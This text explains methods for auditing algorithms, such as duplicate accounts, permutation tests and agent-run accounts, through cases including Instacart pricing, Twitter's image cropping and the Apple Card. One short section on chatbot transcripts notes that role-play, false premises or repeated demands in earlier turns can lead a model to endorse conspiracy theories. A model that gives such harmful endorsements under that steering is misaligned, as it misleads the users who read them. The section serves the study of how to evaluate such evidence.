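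Reports are much more useful when they record the user's environment: the version, the settings, the route of access and the age of the session. An analyst who knows which tenth to look at needs about 840 observations per period from the whole user base, of which 84 will fall in that tenth. An analyst who doesn't know might test 20 different slices, and would then have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. A stricter significance level of 0.25 per cent reduces that risk but raises the requirement to about 1,570 observations, still less than a quarter of 6,600. Controlled comparisons avoid much of this search by holding the environment constant. Few programmers would have thought to mention that they had just come back from lunch, however, and an analyst can sort reports only by circumstances that someone recorded.

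## Controlled comparisons with volunteers

An organiser can remove much of this variation by telling volunteers what to request and when. If everyone searches at the same moment, an update to the index cannot cause differences between their results. The organiser can also set up duplicate accounts that should get identical results, ask volunteers to repeat their requests, assign treatments at random, or compare each volunteer's own results under different conditions.

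| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | Changes over time, such as new prices and silent updates | All differences between accounts, devices and places |
| Identical inputs | Differences in what people typed or chose | Faults that only other inputs would expose |
| Duplicate control accounts | Noise from servers, A/B tests and random sampling, which the auditor measures and subtracts | Noise that affects real accounts but not new ones |
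| Repeated requests | Random error from one request to the next | Anything fixed for that user, such as an A/B test group |
| Random assignment | Systematic differences between groups, including ones nobody recorded | Chance imbalances, which can be large in small groups |
| Within-person comparison | Stable differences between people | Changes over time, and any effect of the first condition on the second |

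Auditors usually combine several controls. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), an audit of Amazon, ran the searches for all its accounts at the same time in the same version of Firefox and waited 20 minutes between searches to avoid the carry-over effect.

Repeated requests by one volunteer don't average out differences between people, so spreading the same number of requests across more volunteers reduces the error. In the hotel-room example, if prices also differ by a fixed 3 dollars or so between people, one volunteer who checks 100 times gets an average with a typical error of 3.16 dollars. The error falls to 1.38 dollars with ten volunteers who check ten times each, and to 1.04 dollars with 100 volunteers who check once each.

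### Control accounts and the noise floor

Hannák and colleagues relied on duplicate accounts in their search study, which first appeared in 2013. They paid each participant two dollars through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants routed their browsers through the researchers' server and opened a web page that ran 80 searches automatically. Whenever a search reached the server, two scripts sent the same search from new accounts with almost no history. All three searches went to the same address at the search engine, which kept differences between data centres out of the comparison.

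The two new accounts should have received the same page. The rate at which their results differed anyway is the noise floor, the amount of variation that identical requests produce on their own. Hannák's team counted only the variation above that floor as personalisation:

personalisation = (rate at which participant and control differ) − (rate at which the two controls differ)

If the controls differed from each other in 10 per cent of results and participants differed from controls in 21.7 per cent, personalisation would account for 11.7 points, the average found for Google. An auditor without controls would have attributed all 21.7 points to personalisation.

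The subtraction assumes that a participant's search and a control's search differ only in the account. This was not quite true on Google, because participants' searches had to use an unencrypted connection while the controls used an encrypted one. The researchers tested the effect for a week with three automated browsers and judged it smaller than the noise. Their data support this for the order of the results but not for which results appeared. The overlap scores imply that two encrypted browsers differed on roughly one result in a thousand, while an encrypted and an unencrypted browser differed on about one in forty. The connection may therefore account for a small part of the Google figure. However, Google also disabled some personalisation on unencrypted pages, which would lower the estimate.

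The researchers made every search appear to come from their own server, but this did not fully hold location constant. When they examined the most personalised Google results by hand, most of the differences concerned location. Participants in different states who searched for a chain such as Home Depot got different branches, presumably because Google had learned where they lived in some other way.

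Hannák and colleagues also used duplicates in their experiments with invented accounts. To test gender, they made one male account, one "other" account and two identical female accounts. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so the male account would have to differ from them by more than that to count as evidence of an effect.

A single pair of duplicate accounts can mislead when a company runs A/B tests. If the company splits accounts evenly between two versions, both duplicates get the same version half the time, and the noise floor then appears to be zero. If the male account gets the other version, the effect of the A/B test will look like an effect of gender. With five pairs of duplicates, the chance that no pair is split between versions is only 1 in 32.

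### The Instacart study of September 2025

Instacart is an American service for ordering groceries from local shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software lets retailers test different prices on different customers. Three organisations investigated whether shoppers were seeing different prices at the same time: the magazine publisher and testing organisation Consumer Reports, the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative, and the nonprofit news outlet More Perfect Union. They published the results in *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025).

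Consumer Reports emailed members who had already taken part in at least one of its research projects, and the organisers also recruited through social media and among More Perfect Union's members. On the sign-up page, Consumer Reports' *Grocery Pricing*, volunteers read that AI pricing tools could charge people according to what companies think they know about them, so they expected to find differences. The researchers checked each price against a screenshot, which made this expectation less of a problem than it would have been if volunteers had been judging whether something was offensive.

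Volunteers joined one of four video calls, each devoted to one shop. The shops were a Safeway in Seattle, a Safeway in Washington, D.C., and Targets in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. A researcher helped volunteers open an Instacart account if they had none, select the shop, and add the same 18 to 20 products to their carts. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything. For a fifth test, people gathered in a conference room about a mile from a second Safeway in Washington, D.C., and shopped on their own devices.

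Two reports of the same tests differ on the number of participants. Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (2025) refers to more than 400 shoppers, whereas Fortune's *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI* (2025) refers to about 200 volunteers in four cities. The researchers received prices from 437 people but based all their findings on the 193 usable submissions, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. In the other submissions, people had left out items, chosen the wrong size of cereal box, or selected a Target in Minneapolis instead of the one in Saint Paul.

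Of the products tested, 74 per cent appeared at more than one price. Among those, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7 per cent on average. In Seattle, for example, some shoppers saw a total of $114.34 and others $123.93.

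The pattern of prices is stronger evidence than the size of the gaps. A volunteer who picks the wrong box of crackers produces a total that nobody else has. But shoppers fell into groups that saw the same price for every item. Nearly everyone at the Saint Paul Target belonged to one of seven such groups, and only 3 per cent had a total that matched nobody else's. Mistakes would not give several people the same list of 20 prices. Location could not fully explain the differences either, because people sitting together in the conference room saw the same kind of variation.

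In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. The researchers kept these results out of their main figures.

### What the shopping test could and could not show

Instacart did not dispute that people saw different prices. It replied that these were short A/B tests in which it assigned customers to groups at random by product category and store location, and that neither it nor its retail partners used personal or behavioural data to set item prices. It had told the researchers that only ten retail partners ran such tests. Target was not one of the ten, but Instacart had been copying Target's public prices and testing how much to add for its own costs.

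On December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after publication, Instacart ended all item price tests and promised that two families shopping for the same things at the same time in the same store would see the same prices. The Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company had offered the service since 2023 and declined to say how many customers it had affected. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and food brands may still test promotions and discounts.

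The study therefore established, with the company's confirmation, that shoppers saw different prices for the same goods at the same time, but not that personal traits decided who saw which price. Groundwork Collaborative compared average prices by age, race, gender and income and found only small differences that chance could explain. It also found no effect of past Instacart use, but it had no shopping history for the Safeway tests.

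The sample size limits how much this rules out. A range of 7 per cent from the lowest total to the highest is consistent with a typical spread of about 2.5 per cent around the average. With that spread, if a trait split the 193 shoppers in half, the study would have detected an average gap of 1 per cent between the halves about four times in five, but a gap of half a per cent only a little more than one time in four. A large average effect of gender or income is therefore unlikely among these volunteers, who were not a representative sample. A small effect, or one limited to a few people, could have gone unnoticed.

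Duplicate accounts would have made the test more informative. If two new accounts with the same profile had gotten different prices as often as two strangers did, random assignment would have been the simplest explanation. If duplicates had nearly always gotten the same price, the researchers would have had a reason to look for a trait that determined it.

*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two of the investigators, points out that Instacart and Eversight patents describe grouping customers by purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. The patents are evidence that the companies had thought of personal pricing, but they don't show that anyone in the test received a personal price. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to document what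 they use to set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) notes that the orders are part of a study and imply no finding of wrongdoing. The companies' records could show whether anyone received a personal price far more directly than a test with more volunteers could.

Two of the study's most quoted figures are weaker than the rest. One is that 92 per cent of shoppers in Seattle paid more than the lowest total. Only 8 per cent, probably three or four people, got that total, so almost everyone was bound to pay more. The other is that 62 per cent of shoppers at that store saw the highest of four prices for a box of Wheat Thins. If this was the normal price, as Instacart's statement that "most customers see the standard price" would suggest, the others were getting a discount. The study had no record of prices before the tests, so it cannot show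 whether the tests raised prices on average.

The other figure is the $1,200 a year that the price differences could cost a household of four. It comes from taking 7 per cent of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends in a year. The difference would reach that amount only if one family got roughly the highest total on every order and another got the lowest. Instacart called the projection "statistically indefensible", and the company was right if it assigned prices afresh for each order. With weekly orders and a spread of 2.5 per cent, chance would then typically raise or lower a family's yearly bill by about $60. That $60 would be higher if families stayed in the same group for months, and Instacart has not published how long its tests lasted.

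### Counting what chance could do

When a trait seems to correlate with the price, a permutation test measures how likely that correlation would be by chance. The test doesn't assume that prices follow a bell curve, and it works for small groups.

Consider eight volunteers who check the same product in the same store at the same moment. Four have iPhones, four have Android phones, and the iPhone users see the four highest prices. If phones have nothing to do with prices, the same eight prices would have appeared whoever held which phone, and any four of the eight shoppers could equally well have been the ones with iPhones. The number of ways to choose four people from eight is

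8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

Only one of those 70 choices picks out the four highest prices, so the probability of getting this split by chance is 1 in 70, or about 1.4 per cent. An auditor who would also have reported the opposite result, that Android users pay more, has to count that split too, which raises the probability to 2 in 70.

The same method works when the iPhone users did not see the four highest prices. If they saw the first, second, third and fifth highest, two of the 70 choices are at least that extreme, judged by the sum of the ranks. Ties weaken the evidence. If five shoppers share the top price and all four iPhone users are among them, five of the 70 choices are equally extreme, and the probability rises to 7 per cent. A large study has too many possible choices to list, so a computer shuffles the labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data look at least as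 extreme as the real data. In a study like Instacart's, it should shuffle labels only within each store, because the baskets differed between stores.

The 1 in 70 figure is valid only if every choice of four is equally likely when phones don't matter. An organiser can guarantee this by assigning the phones at random. A low probability is then evidence that the phone itself affects the price, since the only other explanation is that chance gave those four people the iPhones.

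When people bring their own phones, the phone may not be the only difference between the groups, because iPhone owners may also be richer, live elsewhere or shop more often. The test can still be useful if the company claims to assign prices at random, as Instacart did. If that claim is true, all 70 pairings are equally likely whatever phones people own, so a perfect split is evidence against it. The split doesn't show that the phone was the reason, because the company could have used income or something else associated with phone ownership.

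The auditor must also choose the trait before looking at the prices. Someone who tries ten unrelated traits, each dividing the group in half, has about a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect split in either direction. The eight observations must also be independent. If the company sets one price per household and the eight shoppers belong to two households, one with iPhones and one with Androids, there are only two ways to assign the prices, and the iPhone household would get the higher one by chance half the time.

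### Chris Parr's fake customer

In the summer of 2026, Chris Parr, a YouTuber known as Chris the Producer, tried to show that apps charge people based on their personal data. His video got more than 1.3 million views. He told Economic Liberties (2026), in *Want a Fair Price?*, that he registered a company in Wyoming under the name Frank Reynolds, got a credit card for it, and bought a $19.99 phone at Walmart. He allowed all tracking on the phone and opened new accounts with apps such as Uber and DoorDash.

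An improv actor then played Frank. According to The Daily Dot's *Phone Data Experiment Sparks Dynamic Pricing Debate* (2026), he spent time with the phone in a low-income area and searched only for free things. He and Parr met in a car park and compared Uber prices. Frank's ride was about three dollars cheaper, and Parr reported that Frank's prices were 11 per cent lower on average. The Daily Dot could not verify the results.

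Parr compared the phones in the same place at the same time, which rules out ordinary surges in demand as the cause of the 11 per cent gap, as long as both men requested the same ride. But the phones, names, payment cards, account ages, ride histories, permissions and location histories all differed. New customers often get introductory discounts, which alone could explain the gap. A poor person's data trail could also explain it, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

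The number of rides adds little evidence, because Parr compared only two accounts. If Uber puts accounts into lasting test groups, any two accounts may get different prices for months for reasons unrelated to their users, and Frank had an even chance of getting the lower ones. In a permutation test with two phones, there are only two possible assignments, so even a perfect result would have a one-in-two probability of occurring by chance.

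Parr could have made the test much stronger by using eight phones of the same model, which would have cost about 160 dollars in total. After opening a new account on each, Parr could have drawn lots to send four through a poor area and four through a rich one, then compared all eight in the car park. The 1 in 70 probability would then have applied, and new-customer offers would have affected both groups alike.

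Economic Liberties wrote in the introduction to its interview that Consumer Reports and others had corroborated Parr's findings about surveillance pricing, which means using a person's data to set a personal price. The Instacart study supports only his claim that two people can see different prices at the same time.

### Changing what participants see

Volunteers in the Instacart study recorded what the platform showed them, whereas Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, changed what volunteers saw. They define a sociotechnical audit as an algorithm audit combined with a user audit, in which researchers vary what people see and observe how they respond. An algorithm audit alone can show that advertisers target two people differently, but not whether the targeting affects them.

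In one test, participants installed a browser extension that recorded all the ads they received for a week. In the second week, the extension replaced each person's ads with those of a randomly chosen partner. The swapped ads were realistic because an advertiser had sent them to somebody. Because the pairing was random, some partners were very alike and others had little in common.

Of 600 people the researchers selected, 402 completed the set-up and 244 finished the study. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average interest in the week's ads fell from 3.89 to 2.74 after the swap. Their sense that the ads represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77.

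Comparing each person with themselves made the estimate much more precise. Some people rate all ads low and others rate them all high, but subtracting each person's first rating from their second removes these differences. The reported figures imply a typical error of about 0.13 points for the fall in interest. If the researchers had compared two separate groups, one shown its own ads and one shown swapped ads, they would have needed about 800 people for the same precision, assuming that ratings of the swapped ads varied as much as ratings of the originals.

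When a study compares people over time, other things may change too. Everyone saw their own ads first, so boredom with the study could have lowered the second rating. Lam and colleagues could check for this because both surveys also asked about individual ads, some meant for the participant and some for the partner. People preferred their own ads in both surveys. After a week of seeing their partner's ads, however, they rated those ads higher than before, while their interest in their own fell slightly. Boredom does not easily explain why the ratings moved in opposite directions. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent benefit of targeting may come from seeing similar ads repeatedly.

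### AI agents in place of volunteers

Organisers cannot randomly assign human volunteers' ages, incomes or habits. As in the YouTube example, this makes it hard to distinguish a platform's response to gender from its response to behaviour. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) proposes to separate the two by replacing the volunteers with accounts run by a language model.

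Researchers wrote 14 personas based on US census data and Pew Research Center surveys, each describing a person's age, gender, home, education and political outlook. GPT-4o used each persona to run 80 accounts on the social network X for 24 days around and after the November 2024 presidential election. It read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

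All 80 accounts had the same instructions, but the researchers varied what X could see. In one randomly chosen quarter the profile matched the persona. In each of the others they changed a single signal: the date of birth, the name (which suggests a gender), or the internet address (which suggests a location). For a given persona's behaviour π, the effect of changing a signal from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is

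Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π]

where *Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E stands for its average. In an audit with volunteers, π changes whenever *s* does. With agents π stays the same, and the 20 unaltered accounts in each persona also show how much identical accounts differ by chance.

Fixed behaviour here means that the agents follow fixed instructions. Once X serves two accounts different posts, the agents like different posts and the accounts' histories diverge. The estimate includes this feedback, which is appropriate if the aim is to measure the total effect of changing the signal.

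Averaged over all personas, the signals made little difference. Two of 18 effects were significant at the 5 per cent level, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at that level, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect. The same change appears to push the feed in opposite directions for different personas, so the effects cancel in the average. Morosini and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because each combination of persona and signal had only 20 accounts.

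A comparison within accounts gave clearer results. Each agent read both X's algorithmically ranked feed and its chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Toxic posts were 39 per cent more common in the ranked feed and right-leaning posts were 23 per cent more common, with no significant increase for left-leaning posts. This comparison removes differences between accounts, but the ranked feed also includes posts from people the account doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

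The added control makes the comparison less realistic. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o has no human experience and may react to posts as no real person with that profile would. They argue that the agents don't have to imitate people perfectly, because a bias that adds the same amount to every account's result cancels in the subtraction. However, a bias that interacts with the signal does not cancel. For instance, if the model likes far more political posts than a real 60-year-old would, X may respond to the stated age differently than it would for that person.

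The instructions also pushed the agents to act on at least one post in every five, and the agents never wrote anything. All the accounts were new. X may rely heavily on a date of birth when it has little other data about an account, and much less after ten years of likes and replies. Volunteers who lend their real accounts provide that history, but an auditor cannot vary it to measure its effect.

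## Context of use and the choice of test cases

In an everyday audit, users choose inputs as they go. They start with whatever made them suspicious, then test whatever occurs to them next, and often stop once they have found an example of the problem. Their results therefore depend on how they searched as well as on how the system behaves.

Suppose an image tool has to keep one of two faces in a picture and is fair, so each face has an even chance. A user who suspects it of favouring one group tries pairs of photographs until a result fits the suspicion. The user has a 97 per cent chance of finding such a result within five pairs (1 − 1/2⁵). The tool really did produce that result, but a user with the opposite suspicion would have been just as likely to find a supporting example.

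What people were doing beforehand also affects where they look. Small business owners on the review site Yelp came to suspect that it hid good reviews of businesses that refused to advertise. Shen and colleagues recount that many owners said they noticed this after turning down a call from Yelp's sales team. Owners who have just refused an offer have a reason to check their reviews closely, while those who lost reviews without getting a call have no reason to connect the loss to advertising. To test the theory, the owners needed to compare reviews over the same weeks for businesses that had refused an offer, accepted one, or never received one. Hundreds of lawsuits failed, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific evidence.

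A well-chosen input can settle a question quickly. Unhappy guests on Booking.com chose the lowest option for every part of their stay and got a total of 2.5 out of 10, when they had expected 0 or 1. Because the site calculated totals by a fixed rule, an extreme input revealed the lowest possible score, which a hundred moderate ratings would not have shown.

### What a platform offers and what its users choose

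People who complain about what a platform "shows" them often have in mind what they opened or watched. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, measured what people were shown separately from what they opened. During the 2018 and 2020 US election cycles, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they were shown. The researchers also collected records of which results the volunteers opened and which other sites they visited.

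They distinguished exposure (the links on the results page), follows (visits to a site straight after a search), and engagement (all visits, including those that didn't start at Google). They then scored news sites by who shared them on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| Measure | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
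|---|---|---|
| Exposure: results on the screen | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows: results the person opened | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Engagement: all visits to news sites | 0.206 | 0.134 |

An auditor who had only browsing histories and treated them as a record of what Google offered would have overstated the gap more than threefold in both years.

Even exposure depends partly on the user, because people type different searches. Those differences, along with demographic traits such as age, largely explained the small exposure gap. Like viewing history in the YouTube example, the choice of search is noise when testing whether Google answers the same search differently for Republicans and Democrats, but part of the signal when testing whether they see different news.

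Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' choices, more than Google's ranking, brought them into contact with partisan and unreliable news. The study used data only from desktop computers and first pages of results, and it rated whole sites, so it would have missed unreliable articles on respectable sites. In 2018, 12 per cent of participants accounted for 90 per cent of visits to unreliable news. A group of 20 volunteers would include two or three such people on average, but about one group in 13 would include none and could conclude that the problem barely exists.

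Separating what a platform offers from what a user chooses is harder on a social media feed, because each click can change what is offered next. Suppose a new feed contains equal numbers of posts on two topics, and a user is twice as likely to open a post on the first topic. If each day's feed copies the proportions of the previous day's clicks, the ratio of first-topic to second-topic posts goes from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, and after five days 97 per cent of the feed is about the first topic. Real feeds use many more signals than clicks, but auditors face the same danger. A user who suspects an app of pushing diet videos, and opens every diet video to collect evidence, may create the feed they were worried about. That feed would be good evidence that the app amplifies whatever people open, but poor evidence that it pushes diet videos on people who show no interest in them.

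### Chatbot transcripts without their beginnings

A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation before it, but a screenshot usually shows only the last exchange or two. In the missing part, the user may have asked the model to play a character, given it a false premise, or repeated a demand until it complied. An alarming reply may therefore result from those earlier messages and be weak evidence of how the model tends to behave.

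Suppose a chatbot endorses a conspiracy theory in 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations and in half of the conversations where the user has told it to play a believer. If 1 conversation in 200 is such a role-play, then 200,000 conversations would include 199 ordinary ones and 500 role-plays that end in an endorsement. Role-plays would account for about 70 per cent of the endorsements, and someone who saw only the chatbot's replies could not tell which ones came from role-plays.

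A tester can check whether the earlier turns of a conversation contributed to a reply by sending the final message alone in ten new chats, then in ten more with the earlier turns restored. If the reply appears only with the earlier turns, they are very likely part of the cause. The reply may still matter, because many people come to a harmful exchange gradually. For a claim about how a chatbot behaves after an hour of talk about someone's delusions, the earlier turns are part of the signal.

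### Twitter's image cropping

On September 18, 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted a picture of a video call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures for previews, and the preview of this one showed only Madland, who is light-skinned. He flipped the picture so the two men switched sides, and the preview again showed only him.

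Another user made a very tall picture with Senator Mitch McConnell at one end, Barack Obama at the other and white space between them, so that the preview could include only one face. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that the software might be picking out McConnell's red tie, a user swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

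The flip and the tie swap were good experiments because each changed one feature and ruled out one explanation, but each tested only one pair of faces. Twitter's software always cropped the same picture in the same way, so a thousand people who uploaded the Obama and McConnell picture would only have repeated one observation. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 11,323 tweets about the case and found that the great majority of participants posted only once. Many tweets passed on other people's findings or expressed outrage, so the size of the thread doesn't indicate how many separate tests people ran.

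Some users saw the problem at the time. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the company's own study, cites one who pointed out that a single example could not show a systematic bias. Another, Vinay Prabhu, ran 92 trials with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a collection made for research. On a plain white background, the software favoured Black faces. With 92 trials, however, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest bias in either direction.

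Twitter's cropping software used a model trained on records of where people look in pictures. The model scored each part of an image for how likely it was to attract the eye, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. Yee and colleagues tested it on photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted the photographs into Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with between 213 and 1,348 in each group. They compared each of the six pairs of groups 10,000 times, each time placing one randomly drawn photograph from each group side by side and recording which contained the highest-scoring point.

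A fair model would choose each group half the time. Twitter's model favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. It chose white women over Black men in 63.5 per cent of draws.

Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of 1 point, which applies only to their own collection. They drew 10,000 times from as few as 213 photographs, so each photograph in the smallest group appeared about 47 times. If the collection is treated as a sample of celebrity photographs in general, the margin for a pairing with that group is about 4 points. The 63.5 per cent result easily holds with this wider margin, but a gap of 2 or 3 points would not.

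The result also explains why individual tests were so unconvincing. If a user picked one white woman and one Black man at random, the suspected result would appear 63.5 per cent of the time under the biased model and 50 per cent of the time under a fair one. Even under the biased model, more than a third of honest testers would see the opposite. The suspected result is only 1.27 times as likely under the biased model as under a fair one, so seeing it once is very weak evidence of bias.

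In a follow-up experiment, the researchers scored each photograph alone and then compared the scores. Women still scored higher than men, but Black men scored higher than white men, and white women's lead over Black women shrank. The racial preference therefore depended on what else was in the picture. Yee and colleagues speculate that the model responds to contrast, since most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds that would make light skin stand out.

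### The same software with different photographs

Twitter's study supported the users' claim that the software favoured white faces over Black ones on average, but not their claim that it cropped pictures of women to show their bodies. The second complaint went back to January 2019, when a preview of a picture of four AI researchers cut off the heads of the two women but not those of the two men.

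To test whether Twitter's cropping model focused on women's bodies rather than their faces, Yee and colleagues took 100 tall photographs of men and 100 of women, in each of which the model had found more than one interesting region. At most 3 in each hundred were cropped to something other than the head, usually something like the number on a sports shirt. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* reported in May 2021 that the company had found no evidence of this bias.

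Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, noticed that the pictures users had complained about were tall photographs of celebrities on red carpets, in front of walls covered in logos. They collected 336 new photographs of women at such events, none of them chosen for how Twitter cropped it. The software centred the crop on the body in 138 of them, or 41 per cent.

Both figures can be right, because they describe different photographs. Twitter's 3 per cent applies to celebrity portraits in general, and the 41 per cent applies to the kind of picture in which users had seen the fault. The latter share also varied by event. It was 24 of 127 at the 2016 Emmys and 33 of 42 at that year's ESPYs, a sports awards show. Photographs from the same event have similar backdrops, so the 336 photographs are closer to seven independent observations than to hundreds.

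The second study supported the users' claim about how often the software cropped out women's heads, but it could not test their comparison with men because it included no men. Its evidence also points away from their theory of the cause, since the crops tended to centre on a logo or an accessory, and a man in front of the same wall might have had his head cropped out too. Yee and colleagues argue that such a crop can demean a woman whatever the software was responding to, because viewers see only the result.

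Prabhu and his co-authors also repeated the face test with images made to the exact proportions of the Obama and McConnell image.

| | Users' tests | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Whoever the user chose | Celebrities, drawn at random | Volunteers' research portraits, drawn at random |
| Layout | Often very tall, with a white gap | Side by side, with no gap | Very tall, with a white gap |
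| Number of tests | Unknown, with many repeats | 10,000 per pairing | 500 per pairing |
| White women chosen over Black men | No count | 63.5% | 89.6% |

In the new layout, the software also chose white women over Black women in 409 of 500 pictures and white men over Black men in 294 of 500. The bias was much larger in pictures like those users had made than in Twitter's own test. This result fits poorly with the contrast theory, since the space between the faces was white. It is also the opposite of the result of Prabhu's own 92 trials with portraits from the same database.

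Prabhu and colleagues found that a small change to the shape, lighting or background of the pictures could change which group the cropping favoured, and warned that an auditor could therefore get almost any result by adjusting the test set. Apple's cropping model, given the same pictures, chose the Black face over the white one in 73 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the pairing. In the Obama and McConnell picture, it scored McConnell's red tie highest, so the tie theory would have been a good guess about Apple's model, although it was wrong about Twitter's.

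Twitter stopped using the model to crop photographs in May 2021. It based this decision on more than the size of the bias. Users had also complained that they had no say in the cropping, and the company agreed that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

### The Apple Card

Users could not change an input and try again with the Apple Card, as anyone could with a picture in the cropping case. Apple launched the credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. Hansson first tweeted about it on November 7, 2019, reporting the gap between his credit limit and his wife's and saying that customer service staff could not explain it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* quotes his tweet, which said that he and his wife had no separate bank accounts, credit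 cards or assets.

Comparing a husband's credit limit with his wife's controls for the home, income and tax return they share, but the two may differ in more than sex, and lenders assess people individually. If limits often differ within couples for reasons unrelated to sex, the husband will have a much higher limit in many couples and the wife will in many others. A thread that begins with one husband's higher limit is likely to attract more reports from couples in which the husband's limit is higher.

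Goldman Sachs denied any bias and said it did not collect applicants' gender or marital status. Within days it reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' credit limits to match their husbands'. This corrected the two cases but did not show why the limits had differed.

New York's financial regulator opened an inquiry that month and published its findings in March 2021, in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and asked the bank to explain each of their cases. They also ran a regression analysis on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, from the card's launch to the first complaints. In its simplest form, such an analysis fits an equation like this:

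credit limit = *a* + *b* × (1 if the applicant is a woman, otherwise 0) + *c* × credit characteristics + error

If *b* is close to zero, women and men with the same credit characteristics get similar limits. The Department found that they had "similar Apple Card application outcomes". It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral rule that produces unequal results for a protected group. It did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

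The inquiry also explained how couples with shared finances could get such different credit limits. Spouses typically had different credit scores, and often only one was named on the mortgage. One might have several cards and a credit line, while the other had a single card. These details were in each person's credit file, so a spouse who thought only of the joint bank account would have missed them. A good score did not guarantee a high limit either, because there are many kinds of credit score, and the lender may not use the one the customer has seen.

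### What the inquiry did not rule out

With almost 400,000 applicants, random error would have been very small. The conclusion depends much more on which characteristics the analysis held constant, and the Department published neither its equation nor its estimates.

Holding credit history constant can hide a large gap between men's and women's credit limits. Suppose a bank sets a credit limit of 10,000 dollars for people with long credit histories and 4,000 dollars for people with short ones. If 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have long histories, the average limit is 7,600 dollars for men and 6,400 for women. A regression that includes length of credit history would estimate *b* as zero, because men and women with the same history get the same limit. This is the right analysis for testing whether the bank treats equally qualified women worse, but not for testing whether women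 get less credit. The Department made a similar point when it warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

The published report also doesn't explain how the Department knew which applicants were women, since the bank had said it did not record this. If the Department had to guess, for example from first names, and a tenth of the people in each group belonged in the other, any real gap would have looked a fifth smaller.

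The analysis also did not cover everyone who complained. Hansson lived in a community property state, where the law treats most of what a couple earns as jointly owned. New York is not a community property state, so he and his wife were probably not in the data. The Department relied on the bank's account of its own decisions for the individual complaints. An error in one person's credit file could have lowered that person's limit without affecting the overall result.

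Li and colleagues quote the journalist Liz O'Sullivan, who wrote that the Department's audit fell far short of modern standards and that she had no doubt the algorithm discriminated. The unpublished equation is a fair reason to trust the finding less, but it is not evidence that the algorithm discriminated. The inquiry makes it unlikely that the bank systematically gave New York women much lower limits than men with the same credit records, but it does not rule out smaller gaps or a gap in overall averages.

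The Apple Card and Twitter cases both began with a startling difference between two people. On the first day, nobody outside the companies could have known that only one of the two suspicions would largely hold up. A striking case can therefore justify an investigation without establishing how often such a difference occurs or why. Hansson's complaint was useful even though the inquiry did not confirm his explanation. Goldman Sachs dropped its rule that customers had to wait six months to appeal a credit limit, and the card's website began to explain how the bank sets its terms.

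### Making users' tests more informative

The simplest improvement is to change one feature at a time, as the users who flipped pictures and swapped ties did, though they would have learned more by repeating each change in different settings. In Twitter's study, the preference between Black and white men reversed when the photographs were scored separately, so testing a change of skin tone against only one background could have been misleading. Four versions of a picture, with two skin tones on each of two backgrounds, would show whether the background alters the effect.

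Users can also decide on the test set before they see any results. A group might agree on the source of the photographs, the layout and the number of pairs, then draw the pairs at random. They would need about 110 different pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of 63.5 per cent, and about 1,200 for a preference of 54 per cent. The photographs should also resemble those in the claim. Prabhu's group did this well in its red-carpet study, which took its theory from users' complaints and tested it on new pictures of the same type.

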